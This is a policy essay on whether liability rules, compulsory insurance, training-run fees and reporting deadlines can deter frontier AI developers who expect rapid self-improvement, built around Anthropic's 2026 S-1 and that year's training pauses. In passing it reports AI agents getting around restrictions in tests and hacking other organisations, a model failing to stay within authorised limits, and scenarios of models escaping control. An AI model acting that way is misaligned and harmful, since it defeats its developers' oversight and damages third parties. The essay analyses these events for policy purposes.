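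*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic told investors that it had asked for regulation of frontier AI and expected to keep asking. The company mainly wanted industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development. It acknowledged that such rules, which do not exist yet, would apply to Anthropic too and could raise its costs, delay its models and slow its growth.

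Anthropic also said that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than its less open competitors faced. If Anthropic is right, openness about safety already puts a developer at a disadvantage, as Lyon and Maxwell's argument about companies hiding their capabilities would predict.

Anthropic warned that customers might sue over damage caused by AI agents, even agents the customers had set up and supervised themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the possible harms include injuries, damaged property and the release of hazardous substances. Anthropic added that it is unsettled how legal doctrines based on human decisions apply when an automated system causes the injury. It also doubted that it could buy enough insurance. Its lawyers evidently take lawsuits seriously, but while the law is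 this uncertain, a developer cannot easily work out how much care would protect it in court.

Anthropic also expected trouble from the government for favouring regulation. It warned that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The retaliation it anticipated included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

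In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

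The government imposed this penalty because a developer had set limits on the use of its models, and it did so without passing a new law. Developers deciding how careful to be in 2026 therefore had to consider retaliation for some kinds of restraint as well as future rules against carelessness. Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

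Anthropic's plans for automated research are most relevant to the takeoff argument. In an analysis of the company's S-1 on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, though his paraphrase may be blunter than the original. If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic has told its shareholders that competition leaves it little choice but to automate AI development, whatever the risks.

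Anthropic amended its S-1 on November 2 to say that it might soon reach the threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that the company based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next generation of models. Anthropic had not found that any existing model had crossed the threshold.

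In the same amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed large accelerations in its own research when they happened. It did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of the process.

### Why these warnings are weak evidence of belief

Companies write risk disclosures largely to protect themselves in court. If the share price falls after an event the company hadn't warned about, shareholders can sue it for misleading them. A company that listed the risk has a much better defence. A month before the S-1 appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* discussed how the law firms preparing the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would word the possibility of ending civilisation, and included its own draft.

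Suppose a company sees a 0.1 percent chance of an event that would cost shareholders $50 billion, and thinks they could recover a tenth of that in court if it had not warned them. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million, while a paragraph of warning takes a few hours of lawyers' time. The company would include much the same paragraph if the chance were 50 percent, so readers cannot tell from the warning how likely the company thinks the event is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

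The S-1 may exaggerate what Anthropic believes, since investors might pay more for a company whose product is about to start improving itself. 凤凰网 mentions this suspicion. Mowshowitz instead thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are better evidence than its statements about what could happen, because shareholders can sue over a false statement of fact. One such statement is its admission that it missed past accelerations, which does not flatter the company. Statements that Amodei made without a legal duty to disclose risks are also more informative about belief. He has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm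 of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to KSAT.

Anthropic's contracts are harder to interpret. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of the agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A company that signs such contracts seems to expect courts to enforce them in the 2030s. But the same contracts would suit a developer that expected a fast takeoff. It would get computing power when it mattered most, and part of the bill would come due after AI had made the company rich or made money meaningless.

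Anthropic's lenders show little sign of expecting ordinary finance to end. Mowshowitz puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5 percent. At that discount rate, the $1 billion penalty in the earlier example would have a present value of about $310 million, slightly more than at the 10 percent rate used there. But the yield reflects the lenders' expectations, which Anthropic's executives may not share.

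### The pauses and the shelved model

The training pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents got around restrictions during tests or training and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers. The pauses are therefore not examples of restraint before harm. The companies already had victims to answer to and faults to repair, and might have paused even if nobody had proposed an AI law.

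On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

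In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

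These decisions involved real sacrifices. A model typically keeps first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about seven weeks, so two weeks is more than a quarter of a typical lead. But the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and on September 3, six days after restarting its largest run, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. Giving up a planned product was a bigger sacrifice, but Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2 when he wrote about Anthropic's S-1.

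A long pause by one company would cost far more. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, Anthropic's $450 billion in cloud commitments comes to $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A company that stopped training could still sell its existing models and run them on some of the computers, but it would be paying for capacity it had bought to grow.

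OpenAI came closest to showing restraint before harm when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any public release. But earlier OpenAI models had already caused incidents, and investigators were watching the company. OpenAI may have been applying what it learned from an accident rather than responding to an expected rule.

### Pledges and requests for rules

In a June post, before the summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic did not slow down at the time. It reported in the same post that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

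In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. However, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would slow down only together with the industry.

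This roughly matches the models of industry-wide restraint, which predict that each company will make a small sacrifice alone but not a large one while its rivals are free to continue. At least one rival seemed unwilling to join a broader slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

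Evaluators inside a company could still matter because they may see how it uses its models internally, which outsiders rarely can. How much they restrain the company depends on whether they can stop a release or only report on it.

On September 9, OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Altman had already favored national rules, but the request for binding ones went further than the voluntary testing agreement of 2024.

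Anthropic drafted a bill and, according to an October Politico report recounted by Lansing, quietly promoted it to members of Congress. Under the bill, as Politico described it, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and would need an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. His statement is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

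On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. The accord resembles the voluntary programmes that Lyon described, which agencies set up when political resistance rules out anything stronger.

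### Testing the explanations

At least five motives could explain this conduct, and each leads to somewhat different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Conduct that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected legislation | Restraint grows as a law becomes more likely | The accord and the evaluator pledges, if the companies hoped to make a law seem unnecessary |
| Expected lawsuits and investigations | Companies stop whatever caused an incident, to avoid repeating it | The August and September pauses |
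| Coming share offerings | Caution before the sale, less of it afterwards | Long risk disclosures and few gambles in the months before the sale |
| Fear of the technology | Expensive safeguards, including some that the public never sees | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
| A wish to shape the rules | Detailed proposals that suit the company's own practices | Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's call for national rules |

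Expected federal legislation is a poor explanation for the pauses, because developers paused while the president opposed new rules. By mid-September Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The new state laws did not require pauses like these.

A government can also act against a developer without a new law. The Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models and lifted the restrictions only in late June, according to Newsbeast. During a dispute between Anthropic and the administration that month, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. The article suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release a model. This was speculation, but it predates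 the July disclosures. It also suggests that developers in 2026 had more to fear from sudden decisions by officials than from bills in Congress.

Lawsuits and investigations are a better explanation for the pauses. A senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by mid-September. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of the whole industry, which Axios reported had been under way for weeks. A company that repeats a failure it already knows about is much easier to sue for negligence, so it has good reason to stop until it fixes the problem. But fear of lawsuits does not explain why the companies asked for new rules, since those rules would give them more duties to breach.

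The timing of the share offerings is also consistent with a financial motive. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown just as it was preparing to go public. OpenAI's lawyers were preparing a listing too. A scandal shortly before a share sale can be very expensive. But investors also want growth, and a cancelled product launch can worry them. If the companies cared only about the sale, they might have made smaller and quieter changes.

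Real fear of the technology explains why OpenAI would give up a release after worrying test results, but it fits less well with Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone. Defenders of this explanation can reply that a frightened developer might keep going if it believed that stopping would let a less careful rival take the lead. That may be true, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute, because fear would then be compatible with both pausing and continuing.

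The pauses alone don't show why developers paused, because several motives would have produced them. Suppose a frightened developer would pause after such an incident 90 percent of the time, and a developer worried only about lawsuits would pause 80 percent of the time. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, a pause raises the probability that fear was the reason from 50 to only about 53 percent. Conduct is much stronger evidence when one motive would produce it and another would not, as when a company secretly adopts an expensive safeguard.

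### The dispute over the companies' motives

Critics think the companies want rules they can control. Lansing argues that talking openly about danger is good publicity and makes Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public, while the company tries to keep regulation in its own hands. Lansing points out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which was far weaker than SB 1047. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain restrictions that would hurt its competitors, especially companies that publish open-weight models. He notes that Anthropic kept building more powerful models while it revised its own safety commitments.

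*What could be more topical on the EAF* describes critics who say Anthropic appeared to support robust oversight while opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections, and enforcement before any harm had occurred. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws without providing the very strong federal standard the company had said it would want in return. OpenAI faces a similar suspicion because its president helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation.

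Anthropic's defenders reply that its message can serve the company's interests and still be honest. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argue that its support for regulation is good marketing because it is sincere, and that people should listen to it. Anthropic lost government business rather than drop its limits on military use. A company interested only in profit could have avoided that dispute with the Pentagon by agreeing to the government's terms. Anthropic also told investors that the rules it wanted could slow its growth relative to competitors.

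Cimino said that the draft bill did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. He said the bill would set federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, but would let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers and let state courts continue to award damages. OpenAI has said that it does not direct Leading the Future and that no outside political group speaks for it. It says it supports thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful systems and public accountability.

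The critics have the stronger case on the details of the proposed rules, where a company's interest is easiest to see, but the defenders have the stronger one on the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic could expect to lose money by refusing. A developer can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that costs it least. For deterrence, sincerity matters less than whether the company would change its conduct if the prospect of regulation disappeared, and neither side has much evidence about that.

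### What this means for the takeoff argument

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. They also devoted money and attention to courts, regulators and shareholders. A developer can evidently expect very rapid progress and still care about consequences. If belief in a fast takeoff cancelled every kind of deterrence, both companies would have kept training and treated investigators as a temporary nuisance.

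But the takeoff argument applies to penalties that arrive late, and most of the costs these companies faced were near-term. Suppose a scandal one month before a share sale would take 5 percent, or $50 billion, off the value of a $1 trillion company. At the yearly takeoff rate of 0.5 used earlier, there is a 96 percent chance that markets will still work in a month, so the owners' expected loss from the scandal is still about $48 billion. The same rate reduces the expected loss from a fine three years away by more than three quarters. A developer that ignored every fine due after 2029 could therefore have behaved exactly as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

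The companies may also hold a weaker belief than the argument requires. Anthropic told investors that progress might soon accelerate sharply and that it wanted people to remain in control when that happened, but it did not tell them that courts would stop working. Its request for another hearing in the Pentagon case is consistent with a belief that legal decisions will still matter, although a company with this much at stake would probably appeal even if it doubted that.

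It is unclear whether either company would have paused without an accident, and whether a rule expected several years from now changes how they use AI in their own research. Internal records could help answer these questions. If executives discussed investigations or the share sale when they approved the August pauses, outside pressure probably contributed. If they discussed only test results, fear of the technology would be a better explanation. The most direct evidence for the takeoff argument would be a record of someone dismissing a fine because they expected takeoff to come first.

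### Since the November election

Anthropic amended its S-1 the day before the midterm elections, so its interest in keeping people in control of AI development could have been a response to the expected result but not to the actual one. In late October, Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* discussed a predicted "blue wave" and the trouble a new Congress might cause the company. But Anthropic had been writing about the dangers of automated research since June, when the election was much further away.

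After the vote, Anthropic went public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox. If the prospect of the share offering had encouraged caution, Anthropic might now relax its safeguards, so this explanation can be tested. However, a listed company also faces shareholder lawsuits when bad news lowers its share price, which could keep Anthropic careful for a different reason. According to Mowshowitz, its founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so shareholders who want more caution can sell or sue but cannot easily outvote them.

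There is little evidence so far that either company changed its safety work because Democrats won Congress. The House committee leaders' request for incident reports offers a better test. A developer that complies before January 2027, when the new majority gains subpoena power, may be anticipating that power, or may only want to appear cooperative.

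## Whether law can bring the penalty forward

The pressures that probably influenced OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, such as investigations and the risk of a scandal before a share sale, took effect within weeks or months, whereas fines and damages usually take years. If lawmakers could penalize risky conduct sooner, the law might deter even a developer that expected a fast takeoff.

### What a shorter lag is worth

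Take the developer from the earlier example, which puts the yearly takeoff rate at 0.5. With a discount rate of 0.1, its combined rate is 0.6 a year. It sees a 0.4 chance of paying a $1 billion penalty:

Penalty after three years = 0.4 × $1 billion × e^(−0.6 × 3) = $66 million

Penalty after six months = 0.4 × $1 billion × e^(−0.6 × 0.5) = $296 million

A company that expected no takeoff would also put the threat at $296 million if the penalty were three years away, so cutting the lag to six months fully offsets the effect of expecting takeoff. The same cut matters much less to the company that expects no takeoff, raising the threat only from $296 million to $380 million.

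This calculation assumes that the chance of catching the developer stays at 80 percent, although an investigator with six months will miss things that one with three years would find. The quick penalty would still deter the developer that expects takeoff more than the later one would, as long as the chance of being caught quickly stayed above about 18 percent. For the other company, that chance would have to stay above about 62 percent. A rushed investigation that lowered the chance to between those two figures could therefore deter the first company more and the second one less. It might also punish careful developers by mistake, which would reduce the reward for being careful.

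The lag in the formula also starts at the risky conduct, but a victim can't sue until the harm has happened. If a model released today first hurts someone in two years, even an instant verdict would come two years after the release, and the threat would be worth at most about $120 million. To cut the lag to six months, the law has to attach the penalty to something that happens before the harm, such as a training run, a release or a missed report.

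### Announcing liability before the first case

LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators that courts may respond slowly to harm from AI because they can decide only the cases in front of them. For this reason, Weil wants legislatures to settle liability rules before the first important case.

California has brought the penalty forward on one narrow point. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar argument about its customer service chatbot and lost. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the law does not create strict liability. Victims must still prove that the system caused a foreseeable harm, and a company can still point to its testing and safeguards.

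The CLAIM Act would go much further. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. According to Legal 500, people could sue a developer under federal law if its AI system harmed them through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. State liability laws would remain in force. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue.

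Suppose an AI agent hacks into a hospital's computers without being told to. Under the CLAIM Act, the hospital might only have to show that the agent did something illegal, not that the developer had been careless. But many offences depend on what the offender intended, so courts might still have to decide what intent means for software.

Two Senate bills take other routes. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agents could hack. The liability could be criminal as well as civil, and federal and state attorneys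 general could sue to block attempted hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, so a case could begin before any damage occurs.

Apart from such lawsuits, announcing liability makes the penalty more certain but does not make it come sooner. For a developer that expects takeoff, the delay matters more than how certain the penalty is.

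Developers can also pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract like this generally can't stop an injured stranger from suing the provider, but it may help the provider recover the damages from its customer.

### Compulsory insurance

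Insurance premiums are due before any harm occurs. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities. Developers would be allowed to deploy a model only if they could afford a policy or raise enough capital from investors to cover the risk themselves.

The premium would also depend on the insurer's beliefs about takeoff rather than the developer's. Suppose the $1 billion in the example is a damages award, and the insurer agrees with the developer about everything except takeoff, which the insurer doesn't expect. Leaving out overheads and profit, it would charge $296 million for a risk that the developer values at $66 million. If better testing halved the chance of a claim and the insurer could verify this, the premium would fall by $148 million, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to that much on testing, compared with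 $33 million if it had no insurance.

Insurance brings the penalty forward only if the premium reflects how careful the developer is. Otherwise, insurance can make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents.

At an October 2026 panel (Keith 2026, *Panel*), experts discussed an insurance mandate modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. They said AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

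Shared weaknesses are a serious problem for an insurer. Suppose it covers ten developers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion loss in a given year. Expected claims are $1 billion a year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4 percent. If a shared flaw would make all ten systems fail together, expected claims are still $1 billion, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $100 billion at once.

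Weil opposes using the Price-Anderson Act as a model because it caps what nuclear operators owe and leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap. He thinks such a cap may be acceptable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe, but not for arbitrarily capable AI, since nobody knows how to make that safe. He wants AI developers to remain responsible for the largest losses.

His insurance requirement would apply when a developer deployed a model. A company that used a model only internally, to automate research, might not need insurance, although a fast takeoff would probably begin with that kind of use.

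### A government fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers earlier, with a fee for every large training run. The government would insure against disasters too large for private companies to cover. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from a planned run at 0.1 percent, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. The developer would pay it whether or not the disaster happened.

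Governments already insure some extreme risks, but they price the insurance crudely. American nuclear operators paid a fee based on their plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on the actual risk, as estimated in a regular survey of independent experts and the developers.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout therefore proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people more when their answer is more common than others predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 percent. Everyone predicts that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others realise, so an honest answer gives them the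 best chance of a high score.

The payments would have to be very large to outweigh a saving of hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models, so the survey would still need a large majority of independent experts.

Trout would spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors, which rewards research that several companies find useful. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, while a single developer's gift of $4 million would attract no extra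 money.

The fee might still repeat the fault of the nuclear scheme. Trout recommends basing it on the amount of computing a training run uses, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unless the survey also distinguished careful developers from careless ones, a company could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by training the same model more safely. Trout concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe. The fee would then compensate nobody, but it could still deter risky training because developers would have to pay it beforehand.

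### Making rivals pay for one another

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not, an arrangement he calls shared residual liability. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.

Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion and the developer responsible can pay only $100 billion. If its four rivals had to cover the remaining $400 billion, one with a quarter share would owe $100 billion. If that rival saw a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe, its expected cost would be $1 billion before discounting. That would give it a reason to monitor the first developer, share safety tools with it and press it to accept outside audits.

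Monitoring would start right away, even though the payment would still come late. Companies might also set up a mutual insurance fund, as large American law firms have done, and charge riskier members more. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from antitrust law. Such an exemption could be difficult to get through Congress, since Senator Hawley has flatly rejected one for AI companies.

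A developer might take more risks if it knew its rivals would help pay for any harm it caused. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. But he worries that bankrupting a company could interrupt valuable safety work or leave its staff and technology to a less careful competitor. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. The scheme would therefore work better alongside a law such as the CLAIM Act.

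In a fast takeoff, the main weakness would be that rivals might share the beliefs of the company they were supposed to watch. If a rival's $1 billion expected cost would come due in three years, the rival would value it at $741 million if it expected no takeoff, but at only $165 million if it assumed a takeoff rate of 0.5. An outside insurer is more likely to take that future cost seriously.

### Reporting deadlines, daily fines and court orders

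A reporting deadline creates a duty that a developer can breach within days of an incident. Daily fines then increase the total penalty with each further day of delay. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the state laws cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million, while the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan had no such cap. At the draft's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a single violation would reach the $3 million cap in three days and cost $365 million in a year.

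However, $1 million is only about half a percent of what Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. A fine that grows daily can also be collected late. If a court made the developer pay the $365 million three years later, a company with a combined rate of 0.6 would value it at about $60 million today.

A court order to stop takes effect faster than a fine. The June draft would have allowed both, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). A stop order may also be the only penalty that developers fear more if they believe in fast takeoff, because a developer that expects AI to improve very quickly has more to lose from a month's delay than one that expects ordinary progress.

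In addition to court orders, Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

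Such a high threshold may delay action until it is too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, made a similar criticism of the FRONTIER Act. It supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Officials can't stop dangerous research that they don't know about. New York will require some reporting on internal use, and several federal proposals would increase scrutiny of recursive self-improvement. One of them, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, includes the disclosure and audit duties that Lau and colleagues describe. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a similar disclosure rule.

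The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is milder. It would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI research their systems complete without human review, and how they measured it. Evaluators would also test whether a model could do AI research on its own before its release. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* notes that participation would remain voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could refuse.

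The table shows how far the main federal proposals had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main addition | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Federal right to sue developers | Discussion draft, October 7 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by agents | Sponsors announced it on October 1 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and audits of self-improvement | Outline published November 19, without the full text |
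| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal tracking of automated AI research | Sponsors introduced it in August |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework | Disclosure of how AI helps build new models | Proposed in October |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 72-hour warnings and court orders | Private draft shared with Congress |

At the start of December, Keith reported that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Any bill it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

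Disclosure can reveal a problem early, but it has little consequence for a developer unless someone acts on the information. Developers may also lack the information; Anthropic, for example, has admitted to missing accelerations in its own research. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in February 2026, Dean Ball noted that no rules required developers to test or explain AI systems designed by other AI systems. But he opposed adding such rules at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

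### The objections, with and without a fast takeoff

Sceptics argue that insurers can't price a risk without data on past losses. This is a problem at any speed of AI progress, though slower progress would give insurers more time to collect claims. Catastrophes are even harder to price because there may be no past cases. A fee for each training run would depend on the estimated risk as directly as Weil's punitive damages do. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For a loss that large, a 0.1 percent risk would mean a fee of $16 billion, almost as much as Anthropic's quarterly revenue, while a 0.001 percent risk would mean a fee of $160 million, less than one day's revenue.

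Another objection, that no payment can deter a developer that expects to end up beyond the law, is too strong. A fee can be collected before training, while courts still have power over the developer. But the fee may be far too small. In the earlier race example, breaking a safety law was worth $50 billion to the developer, so it would pay a $296 million premium and carry on. A rule that forbids training without insurance would be more effective, because police could shut down the data centre. The objection depends on the developer expecting a decisive advantage, not a fast takeoff.

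Premiums could also entrench large companies, and this concern doesn't depend on takeoff. Anthropic earns $296 million in less than two days, but a premium that size could put a start-up out of business. Letting companies cover their own risks would favour the rich ones even more. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Trout's computing threshold and Anthropic's proposals would, but a small company might still build a dangerous model. People who fear a race may think some entrenchment is worth accepting, since fewer competitors usually made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

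Some timing problems arise only in a fast takeoff. A yearly survey or insurance policy could be out of date within months, and the law might arrive too late. Suppose Congress took up a bill in January 2027, passed it a year later and gave companies another year to prepare. The law would first bind developers in January 2029. A developer who assumes a takeoff rate of 0.5 would put the chance that enforcement would still work by then at only about 35 percent.
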